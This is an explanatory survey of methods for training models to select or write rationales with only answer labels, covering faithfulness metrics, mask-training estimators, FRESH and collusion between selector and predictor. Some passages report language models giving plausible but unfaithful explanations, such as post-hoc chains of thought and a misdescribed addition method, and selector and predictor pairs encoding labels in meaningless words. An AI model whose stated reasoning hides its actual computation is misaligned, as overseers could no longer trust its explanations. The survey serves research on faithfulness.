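# Training models to predict and explain together without human-written rationales

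## The task: predicting and explaining when only the answers are labelled

Many language systems output a reason along with their answer. A sentiment classifier may highlight the words in a review that it based its prediction on, and a chatbot may write several paragraphs of reasoning before it answers. Researchers call these reasons rationales. One way to train a model to produce them is to show it thousands that people have written. Another is weak supervision, in which the training data contain questions and correct answers but no rationales. The training procedure then evaluates a rationale only indirectly, chiefly by whether it leads to the right answer. This line of work goes back to 2016, when Lei and colleagues trained a classifier to select the words it based its predictions on, and it now includes large language models that reason at length.

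One question in CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, is "While eating a hamburger with friends, what are people trying to do?" The choices are "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". Here *x* is the question with its choices, *y* is the correct answer ("have fun") and *z* is the rationale. The training set is a list of pairs (*x*, *y*), with no *z*.

A rationale can take two forms. An extractive rationale consists of words selected from the input, here perhaps "hamburger with friends". *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Pinter and colleagues, 2020) represents it as a mask, a row of zeros and ones with one digit for each word, so even a 20-word text has more than a million possible rationales. A free-text rationale is text that the model writes. For the hamburger question, a crowd worker hired by Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019) for *Explain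 Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning* wrote "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time". Selected words are not enough for such questions because the input does not include the step from company to enjoyment, as Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) point out in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) lists chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before its answer, as a separate form, though it is also free text.

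The selector is the component that chooses an extractive rationale, the generator writes a free-text one, and the predictor outputs the answer. Latcinnik and Berant (2020), in *Explaining Question Answering Models through Text Generation*, trained a generator and a predictor with this objective:

$$\max \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p(z \mid x)}\left[\log p(y \mid x, z)\right]$$

Training draws a rationale from the generator, computes the probability that the predictor then assigns to the correct answer, and adjusts both components to raise the logarithm of this probability on average. It relies on samples because summing over every possible *z* is infeasible. The objective has the same form in the extractive case, with a selector in place of the generator.

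### Explaining before, with or after the answer

Explaining first gives the strongest guarantee of faithfulness, provided that the rationale is extractive and the predictor sees nothing else. Jain and colleagues call such a rationale faithful by construction, because no other word can have informed the predictor's decision. The guarantee doesn't cover how the words were selected. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) imagine a review in which the writer calls a film about the history of Iran interesting and complains only that it is short. The selector, trained to imitate human highlighting, has learned a correlation between the word "Iran" and bad reviews. Because of that correlation, it decides on "negative", but it passes on the word "disappointed", which people would find a more acceptable reason. The predictor uses only "disappointed",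 yet replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" in the review would flip the verdict.

Free-text explanations leave a similar gap. In *NILE*, Kumar and Talukdar (2020) studied natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another. They argue that a generator that must explain the correct label has to work out the label first, so the predictor needs only to recognise the kind of explanation it has received. An experiment in *e-SNLI* by Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) makes this plausible. Their network recovered the label 96.83% of the time from people's explanations alone, without seeing the sentences.

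Hiding *x* from the predictor also lowers its accuracy, because a predictor that sees only the crowd worker's sentence and the three choices is solving a different problem from the one posed. Wiegreffe and colleagues measured this loss using human rationales on a harder, five-choice version of the test. Their predictor scored 68.63% from the rationale alone and 80.84% when it also saw the question.

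If the predictor also sees *x*, as in a language model that writes a chain of thought, it can bypass *z*. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two routes to the answer, one from the prompt through the reasoning and the other directly from the prompt. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) offers evidence that models take the direct route. Linear probes could read the final answer from a model's internal activations before the reasoning began, and pushing the activations along the same direction could change the answer. According to the literature summary in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), though, reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. In other cases, the model may keep producing text long after the answer is fixed.

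A single network can also produce *y* and *z* in one output. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that this arrangement was more accurate than a pipeline of two networks, used half the parameters, and produced rationales that fitted the answers better. On the three-choice questions, a predictor that read only the rationale chose the correct answer 62.00% of the time when the rationale came from the joint model, against 53.47% when it came from a generator trained without answers. But the arrangement does not guarantee a link between the two outputs, because a large network might learn to answer and to write reasonable-sounding explanations as separate skills. Wiegreffe and colleagues found signs of a link, for instance that noise in the network damaged answers and rationales to a similar degree, but they regard these only as necessary conditions for faithfulness.

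When a separate component explains predictions afterwards, the predictor and its accuracy stay the same. The component receives *x* and the finished answer and produces a reason, but Kumar and Talukdar see nothing that would make this reason match the predictor's own. As a partial check, Jacovi and Goldberg propose keeping a highlight only if the predictor reaches the same decision from the highlighted words alone. Passing this check shows that those words were enough for the decision, but not that the predictor relied on them when it had the full text.

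### Faithfulness, plausibility and simulatability

Faithfulness is the degree to which a rationale reflects what produced the prediction, and plausibility is the degree to which people find it convincing. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) urged researchers to evaluate the two separately, and to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree because any explanation simpler than the computation loses information. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds that, for a rationale to be faithful, the answer must depend on its steps, and the steps must disclose every critical cause. The paper also says the reasoning should be sound, but it grants that a model can itself reason incorrectly, so soundness seems more like a desirable property of the model than a test of its rationale.

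A model's rationale for an arithmetic answer can be plausible but unfaithful. Barez and colleagues recount how Lindsey and colleagues traced the computation that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, used to add 36 and 59. Part of the computation resembled a lookup table for sums of roughly that size. The model's own explanation left out the lookup and described the school method of adding digit by digit and carrying the one.

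In the reverse case, a rationale seems absurd but is faithful. Camburu and colleagues cite a classifier from earlier work that told documents about Christianity from documents about atheism with 94% accuracy, using words in the message headers such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". A rationale consisting of those three words would seem absurd to any reader, but anyone deciding whether to deploy the classifier would want to see it.

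Simulatability is the degree to which a rationale helps an observer predict the model's outputs. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, build on a simple difference. An observer, human or machine, guesses the model's output from *x* alone and again from *x* and *z*. With $\hat{y}$ for the output the model gave, right or wrong, the gain on one example is

$$\mathbb{1}[\hat{y} \mid x, z] - \mathbb{1}[\hat{y} \mid x]$$

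where each term is 1 if the guess is correct and 0 if it is not. The difference has a loophole. "They want to have fun" tells the observer what the model answered and gives no reason for it, a fault known as label leakage.

Asking about a different input makes the loophole harder to use. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) had one language model predict how another would answer a new question about the same passage. Chains of thought raised the share of exact matches by 18 to 24 percentage points, while explanations written after the answer raised it by only about 3 to 4.5. Some of the larger gain probably came from information about the passage rather than about the model, because Llama's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points and of other models' answers by an average of 18.2. Simulatability also has to be measured separately from plausibility.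 In the user tests of *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), people's ratings of an explanation did not predict how much it helped them foresee the model's output on an altered input.

### Why the answers leave the rationale open

Suppose training succeeds and the model answers "have fun". It may have written that a hamburger with friends indicates a good time, that people meet friends to enjoy themselves, or that hamburgers make people laugh. Training on the label penalizes a rationale that leads to "indigestion", but it doesn't distinguish among rationales that lead to the correct answer.

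The training objective can have the same value whether the explanations are sensible or gibberish. Suppose a codebook π replaces every text with another, one for one. A new generator can write π(*z*) wherever the trained one wrote *z*, and a new predictor can decode the text before using it. Every correct answer keeps the same probability, so the objective is unchanged. If the predictor ignores *z*, all texts score equally well. Latcinnik and Berant warn of both outcomes. When explanations are extracted from the input, the generator can encode the label in something as trivial as the number of commas it selects. Jacovi and Goldberg call such codes "just as reasonable" to the model as any other solution unless training explicitly counters them.

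More labelled answers of the same kind would therefore not help. The preference for one rationale over another comes from the rest of the set-up: the initial weights, the predictor's capacity, and penalties on length or unnatural wording. People cannot simply label rationales for faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg, in their paper on defining faithfulness, note that anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the rationale.

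### Human rationales, and the wish to do without them

Researchers first sought human rationales because models trained on answers alone seemed to learn the wrong things. In SNLI, a collection of about 570,000 sentence pairs for natural language inference, a model can guess 67% of the labels from the second sentence alone. Camburu and colleagues expected explanations to be harder to guess, and they were. Given only the second sentence, one network got 66 of 100 labels right, while a similar network wrote correct explanations for about 7. For their dataset, e-SNLI, 6,325 crowd workers added an explanation to every pair. Rajani and colleagues instead hoped a model could learn to write down the knowledge that commonsense questions depend on but leave out. The first version of their dataset, CoS-E, covered 7,610 training questions, each with highlighted words and a one-sentence explanation from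 one worker. Explanations from a generator trained on it raised accuracy on held-out questions from 63.8% to 72.6%.

Such collections are expensive, and each serves one task. Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021), in *Teach Me to Explain*, counted 65 datasets with explanations. People had annotated over 90% of them, and all but one were in English, to the reviewers' knowledge. Their quality was uneven. More fundamentally, Hase and colleagues object that similarity to human explanations measures plausibility. If the correct label is A and the model predicts B, an explanation for A scores well even though it cannot be why the model predicted B.

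In *Natural Language Rationales with Full-Stack Visual Reasoning* (2020), Marasović, Bhagavatula and colleagues described end-to-end training from weak supervision as a promising line of work and cited two systems. Only one of them, Latcinnik and Berant's, trains a model to produce free-text rationales. The other, by Shwartz and colleagues, prompts an existing language model for background knowledge without any training.

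### What can stand in for a human rationale

Later methods draw on four signals: correct answers, the likelihood of the correct answer given a rationale, borrowed rationales, and the model's own behaviour. The first two require no labels beyond the answers. Borrowed rationales can be easy to obtain but poor in quality. Marasović and colleagues had crowd workers judge a set extracted from image captions, and 66.53% supported the answer, compared with 87.16% of rationales that people had written for a different visual task. The newest signal is the model's own behaviour. *Position* (2026), a paper on training language models for self-consistency, proposes using agreement between a chain of thought and the model's behaviour on altered inputs as a training objective as well as a measure.

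| Signal | What it checks | What it costs to obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | Whether the prediction after this rationale is right | Nothing beyond the labelled data, though training needs many sampled rationales |
| Likelihood of the correct answer | How probable the model finds *y* after this rationale | The same labels, access to the model's probabilities, and a scoring pass for each sample |
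| Rationales borrowed from elsewhere | Whether the text resembles one from another model, a knowledge base or a related task | Running or searching the source, then filtering out its errors |
| The model's own measured behaviour | Whether the rationale fits what the model does on other inputs | New inputs, a fresh run of the model on each, and often an observer; Hong and Roth used 1,204 question pairs |

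## Training a model to select the words it predicts from

The oldest method is from *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016). They trained two neural networks together, a selector that chooses words from the text and a predictor that sees only those words. They called these the generator and the encoder. They worked mainly with beer reviews whose writers had also rated the beer's appearance, smell and palate. If the model predicts five stars for appearance, it should also output a phrase like "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color".

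### From a review to a rating

Take a ten-word review, "Pours deep amber with a lovely head, smells of malt", and its rating for appearance, rescaled to a number between 0 and 1. The selector reads all ten words and computes a probability of selection for each. A random draw from these probabilities gives the mask *M*. If the draw is 0110010000, the selected words are "deep amber" and "lovely". The network represents each word as a list of numbers, and multiplying each list by the word's digit in the mask turns the seven unselected words into zeros. The predictor receives the result and outputs a rating. Training then adjusts both networks to minimise the predictor's error plus a penalty on the mask:

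$$\min \; \mathbb{E}_{M \sim p(M \mid x)}\left[\ell\big(y, f(M \odot x)\big) + \Omega(M)\right]$$

Here *f* is the predictor, ⊙ is multiplication by the mask, ℓ measures the error and Ω is the penalty. A selection counts as good if it is short and the predictor has low error when using it.

In classification, the error is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the predictor gives to the correct label. Minimising it amounts to maximising the mutual information between the label *Y* and the masked text *Z* = *M* ⊙ *X*, which is the amount by which reading *Z* reduces uncertainty about *Y*. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Free from MMI*, show why. For any fixed selector, the best predictor outputs the true probability of each label given *Z*, and its average loss equals the conditional entropy *H*(*Y* | *Z*), the uncertainty that remains. Mutual information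 is

$$I(Y;Z) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid Z)$$

and *H*(*Y*) depends only on the data. The selector that allows the lowest loss is therefore also the one with the highest mutual information. This assumes a predictor that is flexible enough, and trained for long enough, to reach the best loss. Lei and colleagues used squared error on star ratings, for which the best loss is the remaining variance of the rating and not its entropy, so the equivalence is only approximate for their experiment.

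Mutual information is high for any text that predicts the label, whatever the reason. *Invariant Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a reviewer who liked a beer's smell. The sentence about smell predicts the smell rating, but so do the sentence about palate and the overall verdict, because the ratings tend to rise and fall together. In the paper's toy version, each sentence is a binary signal that agrees with the rating 90% of the time. Each carries about 0.53 bits of information about the rating, so the objective does not favour the sentence about smell. Liu and colleagues point out that training may also stop when the model has selected only part of the evidence. In "The food is very delicious, and I like it very much", either half is enough to settle the sentiment, so adding the other half barely lowers the loss.

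### Keeping the selection short and in one piece

Without a penalty, the selector could pass on the whole review, and the model would be an ordinary classifier. Lei and colleagues charged λ₁ for every selected word and λ₂ for every switch between selected and unselected words. Liu and colleagues use a later version, which they credit to Chang and colleagues, with a target share *s*:

$$\Omega(M) = \lambda_1 \left| \frac{\text{words selected}}{\text{words in the text}} - s \right| + \lambda_2 \times \text{switches in the mask}$$

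Suppose *s* is 0.2 and both weights are 1. The mask 0110010000 selects three words out of ten and switches four times, so its penalty is 0.1 + 4 = 4.1. Dropping "lovely" gives 0110000000, whose penalty is 0 + 2 = 2. Nearly all of the reduction comes from the switches, because the length term cannot exceed 0.8 here, while every extra fragment in the middle of the text adds 2.

An empty mask would have an even lower penalty, 0.2, and selecting the whole review would have a penalty of 0.8. Only the prediction error discourages the empty mask, and only the length term discourages selecting everything, so the weights need careful tuning. Jain and colleagues found that jointly trained models tended to select everything or nothing. Their version of the penalty divided the number of switches by the number of places where a switch could occur, and penalized length only above the target. With this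 version, the penalties for the two example masks are 0.54 and 0.22.

### Training through a yes-or-no choice

Neural networks learn from gradients, which measure how a small change in each weight would change the loss. A digit in a mask cannot change slightly, so no gradient passes through it. Averaging the loss over every possible mask would avoid this problem, but a review of 145 words, about the average in the beer data, has more than 10⁴³ possible masks.

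Lei and colleagues used a form of REINFORCE, an algorithm that adjusts the probabilities behind the mask instead of the mask itself. It relies on the identity

$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}\left[\text{cost}(M)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\text{cost}(M)\, \nabla \log p(M \mid x)\right]$$

REINFORCE samples a few masks during training and makes each one less likely in proportion to its loss, so masks with lower loss become more likely relative to those with higher loss. The gradient estimate is correct on average, the predictor sees only masks of exact zeros and ones, and the method works for any loss that can be computed from a sampled mask. However, the estimate has high variance because the same loss is applied to every choice in a mask, whether a word was chosen well or badly. Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*,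 tried REINFORCE and found it too unstable.

They used Gumbel-softmax instead, which replaces the digit with a number between 0 and 1:

$$m = \sigma\!\left(\frac{q + g}{\tau}\right)$$

Here *q* is the selector's log-odds for the word, *g* is random noise, σ is a function that maps any number to between 0 and 1, and τ is a temperature. The randomness enters through *g*, so a gradient can pass through *q*. If *q* + *g* is 0.5, then *m* is 0.52 at a temperature of 5 and 0.99 at a temperature of 0.1. High temperatures give steadier gradients but let about half of every word through, so training often starts at a high temperature and lowers it. A "straight-through" variant rounds *m* to 0 or 1 before it is passed to the predictor and uses the unrounded value only for the gradient. This keeps the masks binary but makes the gradient biased. Gumbel-softmax is simple to add and has low variance, and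 *Learn from A Rationalist* (Dai and Goebel, 2026) describes it as a standard component of these models.

Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, wanted exact zeros and ones without a biased gradient. They start from the Kumaraswamy distribution, which covers the numbers between 0 and 1 and has two shape parameters, *a* and *b*, that the selector sets for each word. They stretch it slightly beyond both ends and then clip whatever falls outside. For a random number *u* between 0 and 1, the steps are

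$$k = \left(1-(1-u)^{1/b}\right)^{1/a}, \qquad t = -0.1 + 1.2\,k, \qquad m = \min(1, \max(0, t))$$

With *a* = *b* = 0.5, a draw of *u* = 0.1 gives *t* = −0.06, which becomes exactly 0. A draw of 0.9 gives 1.08, which becomes exactly 1, and a draw of 0.5 gives 0.58, which stays as it is.

This "rectified" distribution also has a simple formula for the probability of a zero. Training can therefore compute the expected number of selected words exactly and adjust the penalty weight automatically until the model selects a chosen share of the text. When Bastings and colleagues tried the same adjustment with REINFORCE, training became unstable. On a five-way sentiment test, their model scored 45.8% while selecting about 40% of the text. REINFORCE scored 42.2%, and a model that read everything scored 47.4%. However, some words, like the one with 0.58, can reach the predictor at partial strength.

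### What the beer reviews showed

The 2016 experiment drew on 1.5 million BeerAdvocate reviews. Ratings for different aspects were strongly correlated, at 63.5% on average, which could confuse the model, so for each aspect Lei and colleagues kept 80,000 to 90,000 reviews in which the other ratings were poor predictors of that aspect's rating. This removed much of the ambiguity that Chang and colleagues later described.

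They tested the model on 994 reviews in which people had marked the aspect each sentence was about. Training never used these marks. Precision is the percentage of selected words that lie in sentences about the right aspect. One baseline was a support vector machine (SVM), a simpler classifier that scores single words and word pairs. The other was an attention model, which gives every word a weight. The experimenters took the words with the highest weights as its selection. Bastings and colleagues later repeated the test with their own selector.

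| Method | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 38.3% | 21.6% | 24.9% |
| Attention | 80.6% | 88.4% | 65.3% |
| Selector trained with REINFORCE (2016) | 96.3% | 95.1% | 80.2% |
| Selector with the rectified Kumaraswamy distribution (2019) | 98.1% | 96.8% | 89.8% |

The 2016 selector chose 14% of the words for appearance, about 20 per review, and 7% for the other two aspects, about 10 per review. It had learned to find the right part of the text from ratings alone. But the measure counts any word in the right sentence as correct, even "the", and does not lower the score for what the selector missed.

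Lei and colleagues also tested the method on finding similar questions on the forum AskUbuntu. A selector that kept about 12% of the words scored 54.6 in mean average precision, a measure of how high the right questions rank, compared with 53.0 for the full body of the question. The title alone scored highest, at 60.0.

### A budget for information

A penalty on length only loosely controls how much text the model selects. Paranjape and colleagues, who masked whole sentences, tested a penalty that applied only when the selection exceeded a target share of the text. The model selected 11% on MultiRC, a reading-comprehension test, where the target was 25%, and 4% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, where the target was 20%.

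Their alternative comes from the information bottleneck, the principle that an intermediate representation should keep as little information about the input as possible while remaining informative about the label. The resulting objective is

$$\min \; \mathbb{E}_{m \sim p(m \mid x)}\left[-\log q(y \mid m \odot x)\right] + \beta \sum_j \mathrm{KL}\big(p(m_j \mid x) \,\Vert\, \mathrm{Bernoulli}(\pi)\big)$$

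The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far the selector's probability for sentence *j* departs from π, a share chosen in advance. The weight β sets how heavily training penalizes this divergence. If π is 0.2, a selector that gives every sentence a probability of 0.2 has no penalty, but it chooses at random. The divergence is 0.22 for rejecting a sentence with certainty and 1.61, about seven times as much, for selecting one with certainty. A firm decision therefore has to improve predictions enough to outweigh its penalty.

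With this objective, the model selected an average of 26% of the text on MultiRC and 22% on BoolQ, close to the targets. Task scores on all five text-classification tests were also higher than with the penalty that was zero below the target, but only by 0.4 to 2.2 points. On FEVER, a fact-checking test, the score rose from 83.3 to 84.7, compared with 89.5 for a model that read the full text. On the beer reviews, overlap with human annotations rose from 49.3 to 53.1 in F1, which combines precision with the share of annotated words found.

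The KL term limits how much the mask depends on the text, which is not quite the same as limiting the information that passes through. For example, a mask that always selects every sentence does not depend on the text but lets all of it through. Paranjape and colleagues prevent this in practice by keeping π below 0.5.

### Training the two parts separately

A deeper problem with joint training is that the selector and predictor can get stuck on a less informative selection, because neither can reduce the loss by changing alone. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) illustrates this with a text of two sentences. Suppose sentence A is more informative, but the selector happens to start by choosing sentence B. The predictor then learns to read only B and makes large errors when given A. Choosing A therefore increases the loss, so the selector keeps choosing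 B.

Jain and colleagues avoid this with a method called FRESH, which never trains the selector and the predictor together. They train an ordinary classifier on full texts and use it only to score the importance of each word, either from its attention weights or from how strongly the output responds to the word. A simple rule then selects either the *k* highest-scoring words or the highest-scoring run of *k* consecutive words, and a new predictor learns the task from the selected words alone. The importance scores need not be faithful to the first classifier, because the rationale explains the new predictor's output. A separate network can also learn to imitate the selections, but in their tests this did not help.

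The FRESH paper compared FRESH with the joint method of Lei and colleagues by rebuilding both on the language model BERT and fixing the share of text that each could select. The scores below are macro F1, averaged over classes, with the lowest and highest of five runs in brackets. Each column shows the variant with the best average on that dataset. This slightly favours FRESH, because it had four variants to choose from and joint training had two.

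| Task | Share selected | Full text | Joint training | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of single sentences | 20% | .90 | .74 (.47–.84) | .81 (.80–.82) |
| News topics | 20% | .94 | .92 (.90–.92) | .91 (.90–.91) |
| Results of medical trials | 10% | .73 | .53 (.45–.56) | .68 (.59–.73) |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 30% | .95 | .87 (.80–.91) | .94 (.93–.95) |
| Reading comprehension | 20% | .68 | .64 (.61–.65) | .67 (.66–.67) |

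FRESH had a higher average than joint training on four of the five tasks and usually varied much less between runs. On single sentences, though, the best joint run (.84) beat every FRESH run, so joint training can find a better selection there, but not reliably. The selector of Bastings and colleagues did worse than FRESH on every task where Jain and colleagues reported a score for it, and Jain's group suspects that setting word representations to zero interferes with models like BERT.

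People also labelled 100 film reviews from the selected passages alone. They were right 92% of the time with passages from FRESH, 88% with passages from joint training and 84% with random passages of the same length, so a random 30% of a film review is usually enough to label it. On reading comprehension, they were right 69% of the time with FRESH, 57% with joint training and 65% with random passages.

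### Learning from a stronger selector

Joint training is especially difficult with small networks. Dai and Goebel tested this on images, with the selector choosing patches instead of words. When they limited the predictor to about 15% of the patches in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, a large network's accuracy fell from 98.4% to 96.4%, while a small one's fell from 96.8% to 79.7%.

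Their remedy is distillation, in which a small "student" learns from a large "teacher" as well as from the correct answers. They first train a large selector and predictor jointly as the teacher. They then train a small pair, the student, to minimise its own joint loss plus the divergence between the student's and the teacher's selection probabilities for each word or patch, and the divergence between their predictions. Both pairs use Gumbel-softmax at the same temperature, which falls from 5 to 0.1, so the student imitates soft preferences at first and near-binary selections by the end.

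This raised the small image network's accuracy from 79.7% to 93.6%. On IMDB film reviews, with about 10% of the text selected, accuracy rose from 88.1% to 90.6% for one small BERT model and from 86.3% to 89.2% for a smaller one. Both students outperformed versions of the same models that read the whole review, which scored 88.9% and 87.7%. But those versions had no teacher, so this comparison does not separate the benefit of better rationales from the benefit of imitating the teacher's predictions.

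Dai and Goebel judged rationales only by accuracy at a fixed length. Distillation should make it harder for the student to select words as a code that only its own predictor can decode, but the student will also copy any flaws in its teacher.

### What exclusion guarantees

*Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* calls the main attraction of this design "certification of exclusion", meaning that unselected words cannot affect the prediction. More exactly, the predictor's output depends only on *M* ⊙ *x*, so replacing every unselected word leaves the prediction unchanged if the mask stays fixed.

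This holds only if the mask removes words before the predictor combines them. In a model like BERT, each word's representation includes information from the other words, so masking at a later stage would leave some information about the unselected words. Dai and Goebel mask the word representations before passing them to the rest of the network. Paranjape and colleagues apply the mask in every attention layer, and FRESH gives the predictor only the extracted text.

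Editing an unselected word can still change which words the model selects, and so change its prediction, as with the word "Iran" in Jacovi and Goldberg's imagined film review.

The predictor may also learn from which inputs are hidden. Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, describe a model of sales at a shop that sells ice cream only when the temperature is at least 25 °C. The selector can hide the temperature on every hot day, and the predictor can learn that a missing temperature means heat. Predictions remain perfect and the selection is shorter, but on hot days the rationale omits the temperature, the only feature that mattered. They prove that whenever a feature matters only through the category it falls into, such as hot or cold, some pair of selector and predictor achieves a lower loss by hiding it in this way. Such a pair can hide the feature in every case from its most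 common category, though training will not necessarily find that solution. In text, the same channel allows the selector and predictor to use meaningless words as a code for the label, which the next section covers.

A word can be relevant even if the model does not select it. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) notes that training the selector and predictor jointly typically does not control what information is left outside the selection, so the unselected part of a review may support the same rating equally well.

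The guarantee also does not explain why the selector chose particular words. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that FRESH does not readily show why it selected a rationale or how the predictor used it. Dai and Goebel imagine a classifier that diagnoses cancer from a radiology report and selects the hospital's name as its rationale. A doctor would learn from this rationale not to trust the diagnosis, but would not learn what in the report led the selector to choose it.

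## When selector and predictor agree on meaningless words

Suppose every review in a training set contains a full stop, and half of the reviews are positive. The selector picks the full stop in 80% of the positive reviews and 20% of the negative ones, and picks a comma in the rest. A predictor that answers "positive" when it receives a full stop and "negative" when it receives a comma is then right 80% of the time. The selection reduces uncertainty about the label from 1 bit to 0.72, so it carries about 0.28 bits about the label. The presence of a full stop carries none, since every review has one. The two networks are using meaningless words as a private code for the label, a failure researchers call degeneration.

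The selector isn't given the label, but it gets the whole review as input, so it can learn to classify the review itself and signal the class to the predictor through the punctuation mark it selects. Training then reinforces this signal. If the predictor gives "positive" a probability of 0.8 after a full stop and 0.2 after a comma, the loss on a positive review is 0.22 with the full stop and 1.61 with the comma. The selector can lower the loss by selecting the full stop in more of the positive reviews, which makes the full stop a more reliable signal for the predictor. The penalties on the mask do little to prevent this, because a single full stop is already short and contiguous.

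*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* describes a code based on position, in which the selector picks the first word of a negative text and the last word of a positive one. The paper also reports a less extreme case from an experiment that applied the method of Lei and colleagues to sentences about the appearance of beers. The selector could pick at most about 20% of the words, in three fragments. From a positive review that praised a "huge tan head" and "thick lacing", it chose only "dark-brown/black color". Most such reviews begin with the colour, so the selector could pick some colours for positive reviews and others for negative ones. The model's accuracy on held-out reviews was 76.4%, compared with 82.3% for a model that read the full text.

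### How a neutral word comes to predict the label

Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, trace degeneration to an approximation that earlier work had overlooked. They call a pattern trivial if it is independent of the label in the data, as the full stop is. But the predictor does not learn from the data directly. It learns from pairs of selections and labels that a particular selector, *g*, has produced, and independence in the data does not imply independence once *g* has chosen what to show. In the example,

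$$P(\text{positive} \mid \text{"." in the review}) = 0.5, \qquad P(\text{positive} \mid \text{"." selected}, g) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 0.8$$

Unlike the correlation between a beer's smell and its palate, this one is not in the reviews themselves, so removing correlations from the dataset, as Lei and colleagues did, does not prevent it.

To test the idea, Liu and colleagues trained a selector to keep 10% of the words, with no reward for accuracy, so it chose more or less at random. A predictor trained on these selections reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews, close to the accuracy of one trained on full texts. The full-text predictor scored only about 58% on the same random words, so the words seemed to contain little sentiment. The predictor trained on random words did not generalise well to validation reviews, which the paper attributes to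 overfitting.

The test supports a narrower conclusion than the analysis does. Random selection has no systematic relation to the label, so the predictor probably memorised accidental patterns in its roughly 30,000 training reviews. A trained selector could find such a pattern and strengthen it, but the resulting code would then work on new reviews too. The 58% may also understate how much sentiment the random words contained, because the full-text predictor was not trained on such fragments. In a similar experiment on beer appearance in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, a predictor trained on a random 10% of the words scored 65.7%, compared with 87.6% for full texts.

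### An adversary that reads the leftover words

If the selector passes on only a full stop, all the words that express an opinion remain in the unselected text. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* therefore adds a third network, the complement predictor, which tries to predict the label from the leftover words. The selector incurs an extra penalty unless this network's loss exceeds the ordinary predictor's loss by a margin *h*:

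$$\max\left(0,\; \ell_{\text{selected}} - \ell_{\text{leftover}} + h\right)$$

Suppose the margin is 0.5 and a code gives the predictor a loss of 0.1. If the leftover words still allow a loss of 0.3, the penalty is 0.3. If the selector moves the real evidence into the rationale, the leftover loss rises to about 0.69, the loss from guessing evenly between two classes, and the penalty falls to zero.

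The adversary's benefit is clearest with a selector that was given the verdict of a classifier that had read the full review. With 10% of the words selected, providing the verdict raised accuracy from 82.1% to 87.1% but lowered precision against human annotations from 86.1% to 68.4%. The selector could pass on the verdict, so it depended less on finding evidence. Adding the adversary brought precision back to 85.7% and left accuracy at 86.2%. The adversary made little difference to the ordinary selector's precision, but with 20% of the words selected it raised the share of annotated words found from 80.0% to 85.2%.

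The adversary forces evidence into the rationale but doesn't keep meaningless words out. It also can't force in all the evidence when a text contains more than the length limit allows.

### A shared encoder and a frozen judge

Another approach limits what the predictor can learn from bad selections. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *FR*, noticed that the predictor tends to learn faster than the selector. The predictor fits the noise that an untrained selector produces, and its feedback then trains the selector to produce more of it. In their experiments, rationales were best when the predictor's learning rate was about a fifth of the selector's. To avoid tuning two rates, they had both components share one encoder, the part of the network that turns words into numerical representations, and gave each its own small final layer. Because the selector also uses the encoder to process the full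 text, the encoder cannot specialise in the selected fragments.

The paper also includes a proof that the predictor must give the same output for any two rationales made only of uninformative words, which would make a code impossible. The proof assumes that training has reached a perfect solution, a limitation the paper acknowledges. Even under that assumption, it seems doubtful that two representations must be equal because the selector's final layer gives them the same mask, since a linear layer can map different representations to the same output.

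The experimental evidence is stronger. Liu and colleagues first trained the selector to signal the label by selecting the first word for one class and not for the other, until this signal matched the label about 75% of the time. They then trained the selector and predictor jointly on ratings of palate. Without a shared encoder, the model reached 87.6% accuracy, but its overlap with human annotations had an F1 of only 8.8. With a shared encoder, accuracy was 84.8% and F1 was 51.0. When training began normally, the two methods had similar F1 scores on this task, 65.5 and 67.0.

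Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization*, instead add a second predictor that they train on full texts and then freeze. The selector must choose words from which both predictors recover the label. The frozen predictor cannot learn a new code, so a lone full stop should not help it. The difference was large when they built the networks on BERT, which can pick up very small regularities. Ordinary joint training reached 92.1% accuracy on beer appearance with an F1 of 20.5, while adding the frozen predictor gave 89.9% accuracy with an F1 of 72.8. However, the frozen predictor has to classify fragments unlike the full texts it was trained on, and the selector could learn to exploit its mistakes.

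### Training against an attacker

The 2025 method adds an attacker, built like the selector, that chooses words from each review to lead the predictor to the wrong label. If the predictor treats a full stop as positive, the attacker can make it mislabel a negative review just by selecting a full stop. Training alternates between teaching the attacker to flip the predictor's answers and teaching the predictor to output 50% for each class on whatever the attacker selects. During its turn, the predictor also keeps learning from the selector's choices.

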